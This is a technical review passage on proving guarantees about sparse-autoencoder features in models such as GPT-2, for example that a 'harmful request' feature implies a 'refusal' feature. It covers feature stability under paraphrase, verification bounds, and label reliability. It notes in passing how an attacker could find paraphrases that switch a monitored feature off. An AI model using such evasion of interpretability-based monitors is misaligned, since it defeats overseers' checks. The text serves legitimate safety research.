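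A better test would bound the difference between the two strengths, which is also a weighted sum of activations and so has an exact minimum over the box. The true number of surviving features could therefore be higher than two or three, even over the same box. Comparing each of the top 20 features with all 24,576 this way takes fewer than 400 million multiplications per sentence, which is easily practical.

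A feature can also stay in the top 20 without staying active. The retrained autoencoder has only 13.9 active features on an average sentence, so its top 20 usually includes some that are off. To guarantee that a feature stays on, the verifier needs to show that the feature's lowest strength in the box is above zero.

The results for Llama 3.2 1B also suggest how little a proof can establish over large boxes. Its autoencoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 strongest. For major paraphrases at layer 1, the verifier could not decide whether 131,037 of the features are always on, always off, or sometimes on.

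### Whether GPT-2 itself is fragile

Ladner and Althoff attribute the small number of surviving features to GPT-2 itself. If the model responds differently to a paraphrase, a faithful replacement network should show different features. They report that 21% of minor paraphrases change the model's next-token prediction.

This is probably part of the explanation, but the figure is weak evidence for it. The prediction stays the same for the other 79%, and where two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the activations can reverse their order. The 21% also comes from actual paraphrases, whereas the proof has to cover every point in the box.

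The stability of the features seems to depend heavily on how researchers extract them, not only on the model. Under minor paraphrases, GPT-2's transcoders keep an average overlap of 0.79 and its autoencoders only 0.37. The two kinds of replacement network read the model at slightly different points, which might account for some of the gap. But in Gemma 2 2B the order is reversed, with 0.57 for the transcoders and 0.78 for the autoencoders. Even autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

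Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token of a prompt to disturb its autoencoder features, then checked whether simple probes on the model's own activations could still detect the prompt's general subject or tone. The features changed substantially, but the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The experiments used Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, so the results may not hold for GPT-2, and a probe for a broad concept may not detect a change in a narrower one. Still, they show that autoencoder features can change a lot while the model keeps the information a monitor needs.

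Replacing one word with an ordinary synonym left about 66% to 73% of the strongest features in place, and none of the selected features switched on or off. The stability of the selected features is more encouraging for a monitor that watches only a few features than the change in the list of strongest features suggests.

The box is probably another reason so few features are proved to survive. As with the truck classifier, the proof has to allow every activation to take its least favourable value at once. An average sentence activates 74 features in the standard autoencoder at layer 6, but 8,433 features, about a third of the dictionary, can be active somewhere in the box around it. Rewording one sentence is unlikely to activate anywhere near that many.

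### A feature that stays on, rather than one that implies another

The result that Ladner and Althoff prove has this form, with H for the box:

**for all h in H: feature i is among the 20 strongest at h.**

Within the box, the guarantee has no condition, and it concerns one feature at one layer. It could be phrased as "if the feature is on here, it stays on nearby", but one run of the model already establishes that feature i is on for the original sentence, where it was among the strongest. If two features are both certain to stay on, "A implies B" is true throughout the box, but only because B is always on.

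Proving that A at layer k implies B at a later layer m would require a box that covers every token that can influence B through attention. Ladner and Althoff's boxes cover only the target word, which is enough for an autoencoder or transcoder because each handles one token at a time. The verifier would then have to add the inequality that A is on, propagate the result through every attention layer and multilayer perceptron from k to m, and show that B's lowest possible strength is above its threshold.

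### Bounds through attention

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about the attention step, such as "this head attends most to that token", over a region around one input. They use an extension of zonotopes that can represent products of varying activations, and the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1.

As an invented example, suppose the attention weights on three tokens lie between 0.45 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The first token must get the most attention, because the weights sum to 1. The first and third weights add up to at least 0.65, which leaves at most 0.35 for the second. The ranges alone don't show this, since they allow 0.45 for the first token and 0.5 for the second.

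In GPT-2's first layer, Zhang and colleagues could prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same in 70.2% of cases when each number in the tokens' encodings changes by up to 0.001. Their counterexamples show that no method could prove this in more than 72.7% of cases, so their bounds are close to the best possible. They also examined two attention heads that earlier researchers had found to attend to a previous copy of the current word. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could prove that one head's main target stays the same on all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other head on only one sentence.

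The second layer is much harder. When they propagated the region layer by layer, the share of cases they could prove fell to 0%. They raised it to 47.9% by treating everything before the second layer's attention as one function, approximating that function linearly around the original input, and adding an allowance for the error.

However, they estimate the allowance from random samples and multiply it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, a search found two cases in which the method had certified a false claim about GPT-2's next token. They raised the factor to 2 and found no more errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. They describe all their certified results as sound, but a sampled allowance can be too small, so the results beyond the first layer aren't strictly proofs. The paper also gives a formula for an allowance that is certain to be large enough. On a small test transformer,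 that allowance was at least 75 times larger than the sampled one.

The regions are also tiny. Movements of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region around a prompt contains no other prompt. Someone concerned only with actual text could settle the same claim by running the model once.

Zhang and colleagues proved some results for a region that contains real paraphrases: five sentences of the same length and everything between them. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, one head's main target was provably stable in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set of sentences. First-layer results like this don't rely on the sampled allowance.

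### Verifying a language model block by block

In their experiments, Ladner and Althoff run a sample of paraphrases through the model, record the activations at layer k, and draw the box around those activations, which avoids any propagation through attention. Another paraphrase's activations may therefore fall outside the box. Cheng and colleagues' runtime monitor was meant to catch the same kind of domain error in the driving network.

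Ladner and Althoff propose a chain of proofs to cover every paraphrase in a chosen set. GPT-2 has 12 blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron. The first block's input region would contain the encodings of every allowed combination of synonyms. Each later block's input region would be a box estimated from sampled activations. The verifier would then check separately for each block that all its possible outputs fit inside the next block's box. If every check succeeded, the boxes would certainly contain all the activations that the allowed sentences produce, even though the boxes were initially estimates.

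The boxes are still too small for this. Ladner and Althoff estimate that the box at layer 6 is too small by about a factor of five. Enlarging one box may not help, because a larger box usually widens the range of the block's possible outputs, so the next box has to grow too. If each of the 11 transitions between blocks required a box five times wider, and the range of each block's outputs grew in proportion to the range of its inputs, the last box would have to be 5¹¹, or about 49 million, times wider than it is now.

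The other options are to use more computation to get tighter bounds or to retrain parts of the model so that its outputs spread less. Tightening one block also helps the blocks after it. After retraining, the proof would apply only to the retrained model, as with Somani's altered GPT-2.

The plan uses boxes between blocks because it is easy to check whether one fits inside another. This creates a further difficulty for conditional feature guarantees, because a box can't express "A is on", an inequality that involves many activations at once. The proof for the two-input network depended on keeping that inequality. A chain of proofs from A to B would therefore have to pass on some of these inequalities along with the boxes, and every check would take more computation.

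### The limits of scale in late 2026

The annual competition for neural network verifiers shows roughly what current tools can handle. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe networks for tasks such as collision avoidance, power grids and image recognition, but no full language model. The transformer benchmark consists of two image classifiers with two and three layers, and its designers replaced the usual normalization with a simpler kind. The language benchmark uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers, but the tools verify only a small two-layer classifier that takes those numbers as input.

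Parameter count is only one obstacle. One of the benchmark networks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than the 124 million of the GPT-2 model that Ladner and Althoff studied. But it has no attention layers, and some of its test cases change only a single pixel.

CORA came sixth out of 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN, which Hadad and colleagues used for their circuits, came first. CORA proved 878 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, though CORA also entered fewer benchmarks. A stronger verifier might therefore reduce some of the bounds for GPT-2, but not below the errors that a search has already found. Those errors also grow in later layers.

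*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tighter bounds for transformers, with an advantage that increases with depth, where a chain of proofs most needs it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) addresses memory, since standard tools have to fit all their tables on one graphics processor. It adapts two methods that developers use to split the training of large models across several processors. The extra memory makes larger calculations possible, but it doesn't by itself make the bounds tighter.

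*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods for verifying individual properties so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that such verification will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain for large models. For example, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses an autoencoder-based stand-in to bound a language model's *expected* error on new text. Such a bound can support only the probabilistic reading of "B given A".

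## Whether a feature means what its label says

A verifier can prove that feature B is on whenever feature A is on, but it can't prove that A stands for harmful requests or that B stands for refusals. The proof concerns two formulas and would remain valid if both had the wrong labels. Researchers have to test the labels separately, usually on a sample of inputs.

### Checking an interpretation one step at a time

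In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) set out what such a test should check. They trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that all its clauses are true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₃", and up to five variables. The network is right on 99.76% of test formulas.

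The interpretation has three steps. The network first parses the formula into clauses. Then 34 neurons in the second layer check whether the formula is true under particular assignments. Finally, the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is on (has an activation above 0.5).

To test this account, they adapt abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces exact values with simpler descriptions. For example, an analyst can conclude that a negative number times a positive one is negative without knowing either number. Bound propagation works in the same way, with ranges as the descriptions. For the 2-SAT network, the descriptions are lists of clauses and lists of true-or-false values. One function, α, translates activations into these symbols, so it serves as a readout. Another, γ, translates symbols back into activations. The four main axioms then require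 two things to agree after each step:

| Axiom | What should agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's state, translated into symbols, and the symbols that the interpretation computes from the original formula |
| Component equivalence | The network's state, translated into symbols, and the result of applying only the latest step of the interpretation to the network's previous state |
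| Prefix replaceability | The network's normal answer and its answer when the interpretation does all the work up to this point |
| Component replaceability | The network's normal answer and its answer when the interpretation does only the latest step |

Each axiom allows disagreement with probability at most ε, whereas a verifier's ranges must contain every possible value. The axioms must cover prefixes as well as components because errors can accumulate. For example, ten steps that each go wrong on 5% of inputs could together go wrong on half of them.

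Palumbo and colleagues estimated the error rate ε on 80,000 test formulas and reported the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. In the parsing step, the symbols matched on every formula when "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" counted as the same clause, which puts ε below about 0.004%. If the order must also match, ε is 84.9%.

Two sets of labels were tried for the 34 neurons. Under the simple labels, a neuron is on if at least one assignment on a list makes the formula true. The other labels are decision trees, which also account for assignments that make a neuron less active.

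| Test of the second step | Simple labels | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted neuron states differ from the real ones | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Answer changes when predicted states replace the real ones | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple labels describe the neurons less accurately but reproduce the network's answers better. This is probably because they never lead to a false "satisfiable" and the network is nearly always right too. A simple label can predict that a neuron is on only if some assignment makes the formula true. Two procedures that both solve the problem will give the same answers even if they work differently, so matching the network's answers is weak evidence that the labels describe its neurons correctly.

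The 18.2% is the share of formulas on which at least one of the 34 predictions is wrong, so the neurons' average error rate could be as low as 0.5%. The 18.2% also counts misses and false alarms together, though they affect a guarantee differently.

To get the low rates in the bottom row of the replacement test, Palumbo and colleagues had to set each active neuron to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting as on. Without this amplification, 13.5% of answers changed with the simple labels and 24.9% with the decision trees. A neuron that counts as on may therefore be too weak to produce the answer "satisfiable", and a guarantee that links the neuron to that answer might need a higher threshold.

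All these figures are statistical estimates and prove nothing about untested formulas. A formula has ten clauses of two terms each, and each term is one of ten, so there are up to 10²⁰ possible formulas. The confidence limits apply only to formulas from the same random generator.

The estimates also depend on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an earlier explanation of a transformer that does modular addition. When they treated two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on later steps, the explanation matched on every test. When they checked whether one step's values agreed to one decimal place, ε was 1, the worst possible result.

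### Different training runs find different features

The 2-SAT labels have exact definitions, so a program can check them on any formula. Labels for sparse autoencoder features are usually short English descriptions, and the features depend on how researchers train the autoencoder.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same data in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the two autoencoders' features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For a larger autoencoder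 on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Across nine autoencoders trained from different random seeds, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had labels that scored well, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A single training run can therefore miss features that researchers would find meaningful. Autoencoders that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active.

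A proof still holds, because a trained encoder is a fixed formula, but it applies only to one autoencoder's feature, not to "the" feature for a concept. Even a matched feature in another autoencoder needs a new proof. A cosine similarity of 0.7 means two directions are about 46 degrees apart, so an activation that measures 10 along one may measure only 7 along the other, which could be below the threshold.

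These differences don't show up in the usual performance scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared the results with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched features was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, though reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the run with less data responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

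The features that change between runs may be less important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, they tend to occupy the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides that region into features differently. A feature that recurs across runs is a safer choice for a guarantee about a common concept.

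### When a set of features is unique

The division of activations into features can be arbitrary. Suppose three features have the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2 in a plane. The activations (2, 1) equal both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2·d₃. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, but d₂ is on only in the first. If only one feature may be active at a time, the ambiguity disappears, because no two of these directions lie on the same line.

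*Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses the general form of this condition. If at most k features are active at once and every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, then at most one combination of k features fits. The paper proves that certain classifiers inherit this property from the process that generated their data.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that stable directions alone don't guarantee stable features, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well and still activate different features on the same input. They also prove that the features are nearly unique if the directions that occur together are close enough to perpendicular, the combinations are varied enough, and the reconstruction is accurate. Their modified autoencoder was more stable in tests. They describe stability between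 runs as a prerequisite for finding the true concepts, since two runs that disagree can't both have found them.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove the most optimistic results in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's activations are exact sums of a few "atomic" features and that these occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions and a condition on the features' directions, no other dictionary of the same size describes the activations with as few features per input. Any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. They also prove that autoencoders too small to learn every atomic feature still tend to find the most common ones.

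Under this theory, features should persist as autoencoders grow, and Peng and colleagues found that many do. On two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, about 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger ones, the largest with 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different texts shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, an older way of choosing directions, overlapped by at most 15%.

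These percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The results support the assumption that atomic features exist but don't prove it, and a unique feature can still have the wrong label.

The theory also suggests that one kind of miss may be avoidable. In an autoencoder with 512 features, Peng and colleagues found one that was on for 96% of test inputs beginning with "ab" and for most others beginning with "a". With 2,048 features, the best match for "a" was on for only 24% of the "ab" inputs, because a separate "ab" feature was active instead. In much larger autoencoders, the general "a" feature recovered. The loss also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use as many active features per input as the largest.

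Uniqueness also depends on the data. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that provably recovers concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them. The same limit applies to a probe for right-hand bends if every bend in its training pictures is wet.

### What a label score measures

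Nobody can label tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers usually give a language model some texts that activate a feature and ask for a description. They then score the description by how well another model can use it to predict when the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on trained Pythia models and on versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers. They sampled 100 features per autoencoder. The label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and differed more for smaller models. Scores were near chance in a control that gave each token a new random encoding every time it appeared.

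The labels may still have been correct. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, and "the word *because*" can be a correct description of such a feature. A high score shows that the description predicts the feature, but not that the network learned the feature in training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem with autoencoders that are themselves partly random. Autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones when the test used five features to detect a concept.

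Joshi and colleagues classify label scores as associational evidence, which can't establish what a feature causes. But association is the right kind of evidence for an implication, because the guarantee needs A to be on when its concept is present, whether or not the network uses A for anything. However, a label can score well even if A is off in many cases where the concept is present.

Automatic labels tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the sample used for labeling contains no other Toms, the label will probably be just "Tom", and anyone who uses the feature to detect the name will miss most occurrences. In an informal check that turned descriptions into search patterns, about half the descriptions were near-perfect and the rest were too broad to varying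 degrees.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* estimates how common such misses are without relying on a written label. The researchers gave a language model texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature was active on those. In an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, they tested 1,347 features with high label scores. Of these, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People who didn't know the source of the texts rated 79% of those that didn't activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples. This suggests that most of the failures were genuine misses.

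Most well-labelled features did better than this, but ten texts are too few to establish a low miss rate. A feature active on all ten could still miss up to 26% of such texts, at 95% confidence. The researchers also excluded about four-fifths of the sampled features, because these were too rare or didn't stay active on shortened texts. Average sensitivity was lower in wider autoencoders, which is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' prediction that general features eventually recover.

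Statistical controls can show whether a feature is relevant to a task. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested which of the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia 70M help predict whether a film review is positive. For each feature, Enkhbayar generated an artificial copy with similar correlations to the other features but no additional information about the reviews. The method kept the 129 features that were clearly more useful to a classifier than their copies. On average, at most 10% of the features it keeps should be false discoveries.

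Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, because a feature that reliably detects dates should fail a test about sentiment. The guarantee on false discoveries assumes that a bell curve describes the features well, which is doubtful for features that are often exactly zero. The test can help confirm a label such as "positive review", but failing it doesn't show that a feature's label is wrong.

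### Improving the labels

Researchers can correct a label by testing it on new examples. *SAGE* (2025) automates this by having a language model propose a description, write texts to test it, and revise it. One feature in Qwen3 4B was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so the system narrowed the label to "can't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) similarly replaced "web development instructions" with a description of the Dart programming language, and texts written from the new label did activate the feature.

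A narrower label is more accurate, but it also reduces what a guarantee covers. If A was supposed to detect all negative contractions but detects only "can't", researchers would have to find features that detect the others and prove the implication for each.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many examples a reliable label requires. If n test examples show the concept, then with probability at least 1 − d, the measured detection rate differs from the true one by no more than

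**√(ln(2/d) / 2n).**

Estimating the miss rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 4,600 examples of the concept. If the concept appears in one input in a thousand, finding them takes about 4.6 million inputs. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidate labels on the same data raises the number of examples to about 13,000. The formula can overestimate how many are needed, though. If a feature's label is fixed in advance and the feature detects all of 150 independent examples, its miss rate is below 2% at the same confidence.

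Accuracy needs fewer examples but can be misleading for rare concepts. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a concept appears in one input in a thousand. The neuron is active on 90% of those inputs and 4.9% of the others, so its accuracy is 95.1%. A neuron that is never active would score 99.9% despite missing every instance of the concept, so the miss rate is the figure to report, as with the driving network.

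### How label errors carry through an implication

Misses by A and false alarms by B undermine a guarantee, as the chatbot example at the start showed. Each of the four possible label errors also makes the proof itself easier or harder:

| Label error | Effect on the proof | Effect on the claim about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| A is off, but its concept is present | Easier, since there is less to cover | The guarantee leaves these inputs uncovered |
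| A is on, but its concept is absent | Harder, since B must be on here too | Still safe |
| B is off, but its concept is present | Harder, since this can create a counterexample | Still safe |
| B is on, but its concept is absent | Easier | The theorem is true but misleading |

The two dangerous errors, an A that misses cases and a B that is on too often, also make the proof easier. A researcher who tries many pairs of readouts and keeps those for which the verifier succeeds will therefore tend to select pairs with these errors. To avoid this bias, researchers can test the labels first and choose the readouts based on the results, or test the selected pair again on new data.

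An example in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) gives realistic figures for A. It describes rules that detect a visual feature in an image from the values of two neurons. Of 7,203 images, 4,000 show the feature. One rule detects it in 2,900 of them and gives 31 false alarms, so 99% of its detections are correct, but it misses the feature in 27.5% of the images that show it.

A hypothetical feature B is on for 300 images that don't have its concept. If the proof holds for all the images, B's readout is on for all 2,900 that the rule correctly detects. In the worst case, those 2,900 include all 300 of B's false alarms, so only 2,600 of the 4,000 images (65%) are certain to have B's concept, even though the theorem has no exceptions.

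A second rule in the same example detects the other 1,100 images, with 221 false alarms. If the guarantee's condition is satisfying either rule, A misses none of the 4,000 images. The proof then has to cover 252 false alarms instead of 31, but if it succeeds, at least 3,700 of the 4,000 images (92.5%) have B's concept. These counts come from the same images that produced the rules, so the miss rate on new images would probably be higher.

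In general, let m be A's miss rate, p the share of inputs that show A's concept, and f the share on which B gives a false alarm. Among the inputs that show A's concept, the share that also have B's concept is at least

**1 − m − f/p.**

Dividing by p weakens the bound when the condition is rare. If harmful requests are one input in a thousand, and the refusal feature is wrongly on for one input in a thousand, then f/p is 1 and the bound is worthless, because all the refusal feature's false alarms could be on harmful requests. Researchers can get a better bound by measuring B's false alarms only on harmful requests. An attacker can still make m larger than any sample suggests by finding paraphrases that switch A off.

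### The choice of concepts is a human judgement

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, raises a more basic objection. It argues that researchers have to choose the variables before they can say anything formal about what causes what in a network, and that no formal method can make or validate that choice. For example, "helpfulness" and "helpfulness that doesn't increase the provider's liability" are different variables. The essay adds that researchers can assess a causal model only by checking whether it matches their subjective expectations.

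The essay is about causal claims, but the objection applies to implications too. People disagree about whether a question on picking locks is a harmful request. A feature that doesn't activate on the question has missed something only if the question is harmful. The same readout can therefore have two different miss rates, and a theorem about the readout can't prove which is right.

This objection has the same answer as scasper's doubt about whether such guarantees are formal. Every specification rests on a human judgement, such as how far left counts as "far left", and a proof establishes what follows from that judgement. But some of these judgements are much easier to check than others. A programmer can read a specification for a sorting routine and see whether it matches what they meant, but nobody can tell from a readout's 768 weights whether it detects harmful requests, so people have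 to judge it by examples.

The essay proposes making that judgement reproducible. Researchers would describe each concept in words, have a language model apply the description, check a sample of its decisions by hand, and publish the procedure so that others can dispute it. The essay suggests that a critic could audit a hundred samples. If these were chosen at random and all were correct, the critic could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 3%.

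For a guarantee, it matters where those samples come from. People usually choose a feature's label by looking at texts that activate it, which can reveal false alarms but cannot reveal misses. That is a reasonable test for B, whose false alarms are dangerous. To find A's misses, the auditor has to collect texts that show the concept, without using the feature to select them, and count how many don't activate it.
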